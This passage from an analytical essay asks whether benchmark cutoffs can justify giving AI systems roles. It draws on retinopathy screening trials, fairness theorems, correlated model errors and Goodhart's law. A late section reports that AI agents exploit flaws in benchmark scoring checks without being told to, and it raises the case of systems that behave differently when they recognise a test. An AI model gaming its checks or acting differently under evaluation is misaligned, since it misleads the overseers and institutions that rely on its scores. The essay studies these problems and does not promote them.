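The trial's cutoff wasn't the only reasonable one. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports trials of a competing system, AEYE-DS. Its maker set goals of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. In the first trial, the system achieved 93% and 91%, and both intervals were entirely above the goals. But the interval for sensitivity started at 83.3%, so the system would have failed if the whole interval had to be above IDx-DR's goal of 85%.

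A system's score also depends on the criteria used to define the disease. When researchers in the Netherlands tested IDx-DR on patients with type 2 diabetes, its sensitivity was 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*. The system would meet an 85% cutoff only under the first set.

The most serious difficulties came from using the system differently than in the American trial. Staff in that trial could retake poor photographs and widen patients' pupils with drops, which 24% of patients needed. At a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany, researchers allowed neither. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) found that only 63% of 875 patients there got a result. When the system gave one, it rated the disease more severe than an eye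 specialist did in 41% of cases and less severe in 5%. The researchers concluded that a physician should continue to supervise the system.

A longer study at the same hospital shows that whether IDx-DR meets an 85% sensitivity cutoff can depend on how patients without a result are counted. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, found a sensitivity of 90% among patients whose photographs the system could grade. When they counted everyone with the disease who got no result as a missed case, it was 53%. Under the American label, however, clinics are supposed to retest these patients or refer them to a specialist. If the hospital had referred all of them, the system would have missed only 18 of 313 patients with more than mild disease, for a sensitivity of 94%, but 900 of the 1,716 patients would have needed specialist exams.

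Poschkamp and colleagues also tested RetCAD, which scores each eye from 0 to 5 so that a hospital can choose the score at which it refers patients to a specialist. At the manufacturer's cutoff, RetCAD would have referred 369 patients and missed 80 with more than mild disease. At a much lower cutoff, it would have referred 766 and missed 15. The lower cutoff finds 65 more patients but adds about 330 unnecessary exams, or about five for each additional patient found. The data can't settle whether five is too many, so the hospital has to decide, as it would when setting a cutoff for admitting AI systems.

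The broader evidence on accuracy is favorable. *The efficacy of artificial intelligence in diabetic retinopathy screening*, which pooled many studies, found an average sensitivity of 87.7% for AI and 75.1% for doctors. Doctors had higher specificity, at 94.1% compared with 90.6% for AI.

Screening helps patients only if they then get care, and neither rate measures whether they do. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) found in a randomized trial that autonomous AI led more young people to get screened and to attend follow-up care. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (LSHTM, 2026) reports on a trial with 2,378 people in Tanzania. Of the patients who needed a specialist after AI-supported screening, 35.9% saw one within eight weeks, compared with 18.2%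 after standard screening.

### Why a narrow role made the cutoff workable

IDx-DR answers one yes-or-no question, and eye specialists already had a detailed scale for grading the answer. The researchers could calculate both error rates from 819 patients, in the kind of clinic where the system would be used and with the kind of staff who would operate it. A general triage program would need a grading standard, a human error rate and an estimate of harm for each of hundreds of conditions, and a study of 819 patients would include very few cases of most of those conditions.

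The role also limits the harm from an error. After a false alarm, a specialist does an exam and decides whether the patient needs treatment. A missed case is more serious, but the system tells the patient to return in a year, and it rarely misses the most advanced disease. When it can't grade the photographs, it gives no result. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker also accepts legal liability by contract, and calls the arrangement exceptional. That gives the company a financial reason to care about errors that would otherwise hurt only patients and clinics.

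The system's decisions still matter within these limits. A patient with a negative result may go a year without another eye exam, and the system checks for only one disease. In the trial, it didn't flag 6 patients with a possible sign of glaucoma or 13 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration, another cause of blindness. It wasn't designed to find either condition, so none of these patients counted against its score. According to its label, IDx-DR doesn't screen for glaucoma, and people with diabetes should see an eye specialist for that.

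## Whether one number can hold all that matters

IDx-DR had to meet separate goals for sensitivity and specificity, so a very high result on one couldn't make up for a poor result on the other. An institution that grants a role based on a single score gives up that protection. The fourth premise is that the institution loses nothing important as a result.

### When a single score is enough

One score is enough if the expected value of granting the role rises with the score and no other available evidence would change the decision. Let E[V | s] be the average value, after costs, of giving the role to a system with score s, and let x be the result of some further test. Then

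E[V | s] rises as s rises, and

E[V | s, x] has the same sign as E[V | s], whatever x turns out to be

The second condition can hold even when other evidence is relevant. Suppose a hospital expects a triage program with a certain score to be worth $20 per case, and the worst possible result on a test of its speed would lower that to $5. The hospital would admit the program either way, so it can skip the test.

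A test that could reveal a serious flaw is different, because its result can change the hospital's decision. Suppose that nine in ten programs with this score handle elderly patients properly and are worth $50 per case, while the tenth doesn't and has a net cost of $250 per case. The average value is again $20 per case, so on the score alone the hospital should admit the program. But if an audit could identify the tenth program, the hospital would reject it, and the average value per program tested would rise to $45 per case. The score is enough only if the audit would cost more than the $25 per case it adds.

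This condition is demanding, because it fails if even one plausible and affordable test might reverse the decision. But it can be met. Once baseball had settled the shape of the strike zone, hardly any other fact about a tracking system could outweigh its accuracy. A hospital might also have tested several programs for everything else it cares about and found them equal, leaving only accuracy to separate them. Whether the condition is met also depends on what evidence people can get, so a score that is enough today may not be enough once someone invents an affordable test for a previously undetectable flaw.

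### Errors that cost different amounts

Accuracy counts errors without weighing them. In triage, a program can over-triage, which means treating a patient as more urgent than they are, or it can miss an emergency. Suppose over-triage costs 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency costs 100. Here is how three hypothetical systems do on the same 1,000 patients:

| | Over-triaged patients | Missed emergencies | Accuracy | Total cost |
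|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 0 | 92% | 80 |
| System B | 60 | 20 | 92% | 2,060 |
| System C | 200 | 0 | 80% | 200 |

A and B have the same score, but B does about 26 times as much harm. The break-even formula rates them equally because it treats every error as equally harmful. With a pass mark of 90%, the hospital would admit B and reject C, even though C does a tenth as much harm as B. In this example, a higher score doesn't mean a higher expected value.

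The result in this example depends heavily on the figure of 100, and people disagree about such figures. For programs that predict reoffending, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates that a missed case is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If triage had a similar range, B would be better than C at 2.6 (112 against 200) and worse at 15 (360 against 200). The two would be equal if a missed emergency counted 7 times as much as over-triage.

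Fixed penalties for errors can also mislead, because each extra false alarm does more harm when there are already many. If 50 of the 1,000 patients are emergencies, a program that marks everybody as an emergency makes 950 errors, for a total penalty of 950, which is less than half of B's. No hospital would want this program, since the real emergencies would wait behind everyone else.

Errors can also cluster in certain kinds of cases. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, describe a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. They want developers to publish a system's result on every test case, so that a hospital or lender could recalculate the score using its own groups and its own weighting of errors. According to an analysis they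 cite, only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

When a language model doesn't know an answer, it can say so or guess. An ordinary accuracy score gives zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong guess, but a doctor who reads "I don't know" will look the answer up and may act on a wrong answer stated confidently.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 factual questions that models may decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is how often a model guesses on the questions it can't answer correctly. The firm also publishes an Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one figure.

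Penalizing wrong guesses can change which model ranks first. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the lead in the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Claude models have the three highest accuracy figures in the results Artificial Analysis lists for AA-Omniscience, with Claude Fable 5.1 first at 67%. But the test's main score subtracts points for wrong guesses, and GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on that score by 44 to 43.

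Suppose two systems each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, so both have an accuracy of 70%. One guesses on 60% of the remaining 300 and gives 180 wrong answers, while the other guesses on 5% and gives 15.

But the guessing rate can't replace accuracy as the single score. In the same results, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero and be useless. When knowledge matters, Artificial Analysis recommends choosing a model for the particular use rather than by general performance.

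### What equal treatment of borrowers would mean

A lender's program flags applicants it expects to default, and the lender refuses them. Four rates describe how it treats a group of applicants. The default rate is the share who would default if they got a loan. The precision is the share of flagged applicants who would default. The miss rate is the share of defaulters whom the program fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of good borrowers whom it flags by mistake. Chouldechova shows that these four are tied together:

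false alarm rate = default rate / (1 − default rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

The equation follows from counting people. Suppose a program has a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 30% in each of two groups of 1,000 applicants, and that 10% of one group and 30% of the other would default.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 100 | 300 |
| Defaulters the program flags (70%) | 70 | 210 |
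| Good borrowers it flags (two for every three flagged defaulters) | about 47 | 140 |
| All good borrowers | 900 | 700 |
| False alarm rate | about 5% | 20% |

A good borrower in the second group is nearly four times as likely to be refused, even though a flag means the same thing in both groups and the program misses the same share of defaulters. The lender can equalize the false alarm rates only by letting precision or the miss rate differ between the groups. If it lowers the second group's false alarm rate to 5% and keeps the miss rate at 30%, precision in that group rises to about 85%, so a flag no longer means the same thing in both groups. If it keeps precision at 60% instead, the program will miss about 82% of the group's defaulters.

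People argued about this in the case of COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending. ProPublica found that it labeled black defendants who didn't reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who didn't. The program's maker replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova checked data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found that both sides were right. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so if the label was equally accurate for both groups, some imbalance in the errors was unavoidable.

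Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that estimate probabilities. In lending terms, they consider three conditions:

- Among applicants with an estimated risk of 20%, 20% default in each group, and likewise for every other estimate.
- Applicants who would repay get the same average estimate in both groups.
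- Applicants who would default get the same average estimate in both groups.

All three can hold only if the program predicts perfectly or the groups have equal default rates. Even coming close to all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal default rates.

The theorem also applies to loan officers' estimates, so it doesn't show that a lender should prefer loan officers. It also doesn't show which condition to drop, and Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation. Some philosophers would drop the second and third. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against using equal false alarm rates as a measure of fairness. Brian Hedden has questioned whether most of the statistical criteria are necessary for fairness, but according to a reply summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, his argument doesn't apply to most machine learning systems in use.

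The theorem also doesn't rule out a single admission score, because it concerns the estimates a program gives to applicants, not the benchmark result that gets the program its role. A lender that cared only about the first condition, and whose regulator allowed that, could build it into the benchmark. The theorem does rule out a test that certifies a program as fair in all three senses when default rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect. Someone has to choose among the three, and an overall score can hide which choice the program's designers made. In the example, the false alarm rate across both groups is 11.7%, which is not the rate for either group.

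### When one system replaces thousands of people

A benchmark score describes one system's errors, but not whether other systems, or other copies of the same one, make those errors in the same cases. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers. If they err independently, a good borrower has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being refused by all five. If they all use the same program and the same cutoff, the chance is 10%. Each lender makes as many mistakes as before, but now the same people are refused by every lender. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), which uses loans as an example, therefore treats the chance that all models fail together separately from each model's accuracy.

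Shared errors have one advantage. Once a hospital finds a flaw in a program, it can correct every copy at once, whereas retraining a thousand nurses takes years. But disagreement is often how people notice a mistake in the first place, and copies of a program give a hospital much less of it. Repeated opinions from one model also add little information. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* measured how strongly errors correlate between runs of the same model. If r is that correlation, n copies are worth about

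n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.68, ten copies are worth about 1.4. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) also found that ten copies trading in a simulated market were right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one copy alone.

Using different models helps less than one might expect, because their errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models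 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

More recent models show the same pattern. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, picked groups of five from 38 models so that the members of each group wrote their answers in the most different ways. Majority votes in these groups were wrong on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for equally accurate groups chosen without regard to diversity. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 real patient cases chosen for their difficulty, most of which included X-rays. All seven failed 11 of the cases, and on one hip X-ray they all missed the same second fracture. Pairs of systems both passed or both failed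 a case 74.4% of the time, compared with 66.8% if their failures had been independent. The researchers didn't test doctors on these cases, so the results don't show whether doctors would have failed together too.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that such comparisons can greatly exaggerate how alike models are. Two students who have never met will both fail the hardest questions on an exam, so their shared failures aren't evidence of copying. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, the excess agreement between models shrank sharply and sometimes turned negative. But their method can also understate similarity, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own failures. If all the models share a blind spot, it counts the affected questions as hard. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common,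 the correlation nearly disappeared, and it came back as they added other companies' models.

This dispute matters for explaining why models fail together, but it matters much less to a patient who wants a second opinion, because a second system that fails on the same cases doesn't help, whatever the reason. The institution needs to know how often the people it would replace fail together. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that doctors and language models tend to err for different reasons. Doctors get tired and give too much weight to recent cases, while a model may change its answer when someone reorders the same facts. But models also learn from text that doctors wrote and may pick up their habits, so a hospital has to test both on the same patients. Burnell and colleagues describe a breast cancer program that was more accurate overall than six radiologists but missed several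 cancers that all six had found, so replacing the radiologists would have raised average accuracy but left those patients undiagnosed.

A single system can also standardize decisions that aren't errors. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 medical dilemmas in which both options were reasonable, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. In 24 of them, no more than 70% of a panel of 25 physicians chose the same option. Twelve language models answered each of the 50 dilemmas ten times, and nearly every model gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of them. Most of the models had priorities within the range of the physicians'. But a patient who disagrees with one doctor's priorities can look for another doctor, which wouldn't help if every clinic ran the same model.

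Uniform decisions can hurt or help the people affected. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers choosing at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, although some of them may have been poor candidates. In a second simulation, each employer could hire only one person. Applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when every employer used the same model, because the favored applicants had many offers to choose from. The employers did worse because they were less likely to hire the best candidates.

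### Weighted sums and separate minimums

Defenders of a single score can rightly reply that an institution can measure missed emergencies, guessing, group differences and shared errors, multiply each by a weight, and add them up. It can then set a cutoff on the total. The triage costs of 80 and 2,060 are totals of this kind, and they are far more useful than the 92% that both systems scored.

But choosing the weights then requires value judgments. Giving a missed emergency 100 times the weight of an over-triaged patient means accepting one more missed emergency if that spares more than 100 patients from over-triage. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and somebody still has to decide how large a formula's penalty for unequal treatment should be. Leaving the weights out doesn't avoid the choice because, as Burnell and colleagues note, a simple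 average weights every task equally. On BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, understanding sports therefore counts as much as reasoning about causes.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the index and avoiding guesses 5%. A model that cut its guessing rate from 60% to 5% would therefore gain less than 3 points out of 100. That weighting may be reasonable for a general ranking, but a hospital could easily want avoiding guesses to count for more than accuracy. Changing what the index includes can also change how a model compares with others. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, GPT-6 Astra at first scored about the same as its predecessor, but it had a 6-point lead after Artificial Analysis revised the index.

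Any weighted sum also lets a strength make up for a weakness. Sharma and colleagues rated written answers from 1 to 5 on four qualities, with weights of 0.40 for accuracy, 0.30 for reasoning, and 0.15 each for thoroughness and relevance. Suppose an answer misreads the X-ray completely but is otherwise flawless. It scores

0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.4

Under a weighted sum, an answer that is adequate in every respect scores 3.0 and ranks below an answer that scores higher overall but could send a patient to the wrong operation. If answers must instead score at least 3 on every quality, the adequate answer passes and the dangerous one fails.

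Doctors separately judged whether each answer would be acceptable care. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol had a slightly higher average quality score than Claude Fable 5 (2.37 against 2.33) but passed fewer cases (5 against 7). These differences are too small to show which model is better, but they illustrate how the two methods can rank models differently.

Separate minimums are much harder to meet than a minimum average. GDP.pdf, a test of work with professional documents, gives credit for a task only if the response meets all of the experts' criteria. The best result Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September was 33.2%. A model that met each of 12 criteria 91% of the time, independently, would meet all 12 in only about 32% of tasks, although its average would be 91%.

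Requiring a minimum score on every test can exclude fit systems. If a fit system has a 95% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it will fail at least one more than a quarter of the time. A minimum can also exclude an excellent system for falling just short on something minor, and setting each minimum takes as much judgment as choosing a weight. Minimums make sense for failures that no other strength can excuse, such as missing emergencies or refusing good borrowers because of their race. A weighted sum makes more sense for qualities that people would willingly trade, such as speed and cost. An institution can use both by rejecting every system that falls below a minimum and ranking the rest by a weighted sum.

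An institution can reduce even a set of minimums to one number by subtracting each minimum from the system's result on that criterion and reporting the smallest difference. The system passes if that number is zero or more. But calculating it requires a separate test for every criterion, and a developer who submits only an accuracy score hasn't provided those results.

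## What happens to a score once a role depends on it

Suppose a hospital combines everything it cares about into one score and checks that triage programs with higher scores treat patients better. It then announces that any program above the cutoff gets the role. Developers now have a reason to raise the score, even in ways that do nothing for patients. The fifth premise is that a high score means the same thing after the announcement as before.

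The usual reason for doubting this is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly claimed that the more people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Both claims are too general to help a hospital judge whether its own test is in danger.

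### Four ways a target can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The paper's basic model is almost exactly an admission cutoff. A regulator wants a goal G, such as good patient care, but can observe only a measure M, so it permits anything with M at or above a cutoff c.

In the regressional variant, M equals G plus random error, so the systems with the highest scores tend to be lucky as well as good. Suppose applicants' true accuracy averages 88% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the test adds random error with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The expected accuracy of a program that scores 92% is then

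88 + (92 − 88) × 2² / (2² + 1.3²) ≈ 90.8

With a cutoff of 91%, this program passes by a point, but the hospital should expect it to be slightly below the standard. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests it is also the easiest to deal with, because anyone who knows the size of the errors can correct for them with Bayes' rule, as in the calculation above.

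In the extremal variant, people learn how a measure relates to the goal from ordinary cases and then select extreme ones. For example, a wind gauge may read too low at speeds beyond its design limit, so its readings stop tracking wind damage. A medical board might know that among doctors who score between 60% and 90% on an exam, the higher scorers make fewer mistakes. A model that scores 99% is outside that range, and it may have gained the last few points by learning how examiners phrase correct answers.

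In the causal variant, the regulator's own action breaks the link between scores and good care. Suppose a board publishes practice questions to help more developers qualify. High scores used to go with good care because clinical knowledge improved both, but getting used to the question format raises a system's scores without changing how it treats patients.

The adversarial variant involves another party with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant tell a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A court that admits any system that scores 95% on a published exam gives vendors a reason to reach that score as cheaply as possible, and they can use any of the other three mechanisms to do it.

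Optimizing a measure further can be useless or harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, and proves that which one occurs depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. If huge discrepancies are common enough, the top scores can go to the systems that the measure misjudges most. A test is therefore much safer when no single trick earns more than a point or two than when one trick earns full marks.

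### Effort moves to what the test measures

A target can also do damage while the score still accurately measures what it covers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them well. Time spent on one task leaves less for the others, so a bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest.

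"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" uses paying teachers according to their students' test scores as its main example. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills on the test. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her students the answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder some of a worker's tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measured ones should be. The best contract can even be a fixed wage that ignores measured performance, if people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Suppose a developer has 100 weeks of engineering time, and its triage program's value to patients is √(a × b), where a is the weeks spent on recognizing urgent conditions and b is the weeks spent on getting facts from confused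 patients. An even split gives a value of 50. If the exam tests only the first skill and the developer spends 90 weeks on it, the score goes up but the value falls to 30.

A hospital can't put a software company on a fixed wage, but it can use another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's results, that employers should group easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another. For example, the hospital could let a program assess the recorded symptoms and leave the interview to a nurse. IDx-DR's role was somewhat like this, since the system only graded photographs.

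### Choosing the best of many versions

A developer can also get a higher score without improving anything, by testing many versions of a system and submitting the winner. Suppose it has 20 equally good versions and a 500-case test with a standard error of 1.3 points. On average, the highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore looks better than it is by about

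1.87 × 1.3 ≈ 2.4 points

The size of the effect depends on the number of versions and the length of the test:

| Versions tested | Average overstatement with 500 cases | Average overstatement with 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |
| 5 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 20 | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 3.3 points | 1.0 points |

A two-point difference in score can decide whether a system near the cutoff passes. A system with a true error rate of 11% has a 22% chance of passing a 500-case test that allows fewer than 10% errors. If a developer tests 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is more than 99%. Under the strict rule, which requires the whole confidence interval to clear the cutoff, that chance is still about 9%, compared with less than 1% for a single version. In practice, versions of one model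 tend to miss the same questions, so their scores vary less and choosing the best one raises the score less.

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. The paper identified 10 private versions that Google tested from January to March 2025, and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models.

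Singh and colleagues tested how much this could help by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference, but a company that publishes only the better rating benefits from chance every time. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper's simulation estimates are less useful because they conflict. It gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

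Frequent testing also gave companies more of the site's questions to train on. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but there was little benefit on other tasks. The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

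### Leaked questions and legitimate preparation

Contamination occurs when a system's training data include the test's questions or answers, so that its score partly reflects memory. It can happen by accident, since developers train models on much of the public internet. Deleting exact copies of test questions doesn't fully solve the problem, because reworded copies remain. *BAITBENCH* (2026) also lists a route that involves no leaked questions, in which a developer repeatedly submits to the same hidden test and learns from the scores which changes help on those particular questions.

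Careful developers check for overlap between training and test data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for copied passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. A court or hospital usually can't see the training data, so it has to trust that the developer made such a check.

A developer can train a model on the kind of task a test uses without ever seeing the test, much as a law graduate takes a bar-exam course. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, don't consider this malpractice. They compared 56 language models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Among models trained with the same amount of computing, those from after November 2023 scored 7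 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on tasks of each kind, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests and about 600,000 math problems. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, which reduced both gaps to about half a point. Giving this training only to older models recreated gaps much like the original ones.

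The newer models seem to lead because they got better at multiple choice, not because they memorized the answers. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, they had no advantage in the standard format, in which a model rates how likely each answer is as a continuation of the question. They had a large advantage when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice.

Practice does improve a system's answers to the benchmark questions, so the higher score is accurate. But a cutoff also assumes that the score indicates general ability. If a board chose 80% because earlier systems with that score had a certain level of general ability, and developers then add 19 points through practice, systems below that level will pass. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied models from 2024 and earlier, so their result doesn't show that later gains came from practice.

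### Exploiting the scorer and recognizing the test

Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer, and use a program to check whether they succeeded. If the check has a flaw, an agent may be able to get credit without doing the task. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated tool to look for such flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks. The tool found 219 flaws and scored nearly perfectly on nine of the ten benchmarks without completing any tasks.

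This audit shows that exploiting flaws could raise scores, but it does not measure how much of any published score came from doing so. Models sometimes exploit flaws without being told to cheat. Wang and colleagues cite METR, an independent evaluator, which saw this in more than 30% of evaluation runs with two models from 2025. The most serious flaws affected every task in a benchmark at once. Such a large discrepancy between measure and goal makes the strong form of Goodhart's law more likely. On the four benchmarks with the soundest designs, repeated repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to under 10%, and to zero on two of them. On others, the tool got around the repairs because the weakness was part of the basic design. A written exam that an examiner grades on a separate computer gives a model far fewer ways to cheat.

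A system might also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Even if the questions are new, the preparation fair and the scoring sound, its score can accurately describe what it did during the test but not what it does at work. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they were running, so the cars passed and then polluted far more on the road. Regulators were already measuring the right thing, so changing what the tests measured wouldn't have helped.

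### Wrong answer keys and saturated tests

A test can also have unintended faults. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI auditor to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The auditor reported major faults in 25.7% of them, such as missing information, software that made the task impossible, or a wrong answer in the key. The rate was 13.2% for math, 38.4% for professional work and 41.5% for medicine. Human reviewers fully agreed with 73% of a sample of 56 major findings and at least partly agreed with 91%, so some of the reported faults aren't real. Removing the tasks with reported faults changed the ranking of models and raised average performance by 9.9% on one coding benchmark.

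Such faults usually make good systems look worse, but with a high cutoff they can also select bad ones. If 8% of the answers in a key are wrong, a flawless system scores 92%. With a cutoff of 95%, a system can pass only by giving some of those wrong answers, perhaps because it memorized the key or learned the examiners' mistakes. Checking a test is cheap compared with these risks. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* that an automated audit of 50 complex bioinformatics tasks cost less than $15, though they recommend using it alongside human review.

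Tests also wear out. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score close to the highest level anyone has reached and nobody can reliably tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 language model benchmarks with the index

S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the standard error of that gap. They rated 29 of the 60 as highly saturated, with an S of at least 0.7.

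That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n, so that a few very large tests don't dominate the results. On a 500-question test where the leaders score about 90%, a 5-point gap between them then counts as high saturation, whereas under the ordinary formula the gap would have to be about 1 point. When they switched to the ordinary formula, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same category.

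Saturation is a bigger problem when a test is used to rank AI systems than when it is used to license them. If the test is sound, saturation may mean that all the leading systems can do the job. But saturation also occurs if developers have spent years improving scores on one test without making their systems much better at the job, and the index can't be used to tell which has happened.

### The 620 line in mortgage lending

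A cutoff can also weaken a score by changing how the people who rely on it behave. The best evidence comes from mortgage lending, where scores were used to judge borrowers rather than AI systems.

American lenders use the FICO score, which is based on credit history, to estimate the risk that a borrower will miss payments. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, released research linking about half of defaults to borrowers who scored below 620, according to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*. Their guidelines cautioned against lending to those borrowers. A borrower who scores 621 is almost exactly as risky as one who scores 619, so loans just above and just below the cutoff should turn out about the same.

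In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) studied more than a million home loans made between 2001 and 2006. Among loans with little documentation of the borrower's finances, lenders sold more than twice as many to investors when the borrower's credit score was just above 620 as when it was just below. The loans just above 620 also defaulted more often, by half a percentage point to one percentage point, compared with an average default rate of 5%. Keys and colleagues conclude that lenders checked these borrowers less carefully. A lender that expects to sell a loan has less reason to find out things the buyer won't see, such as how steady the borrower's income is.

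Two further results support them. New Jersey and Georgia passed laws that made such loans harder to sell, and the jumps in lending and defaults at a score of 620 shrank while the laws were in force, then quickly returned. Borrowers need three to six months to raise a score, so they probably didn't cause the quick return by gaming their scores. Loans with full documentation, which leave the lender less to find out, showed a similar jump in sales at a score of 600 but no significant jump in defaults.

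Bubb and Kaufman offer a rival explanation in *Securitization and moral hazard*, arguing that lenders themselves adopted 620, on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's advice, as the score below which they examined applicants more closely. This led them to turn away more of the bad risks below 620, so the loans they made there defaulted less often than loans just above it, whether or not they sold them. In Bubb and Kaufman's main sample, defaults jumped at 620 but the share of loans sold to investors didn't. Keys and colleagues replied that this sample mixed loans sold to private investors with loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and that the 620 rule applied only to loans with little documentation.

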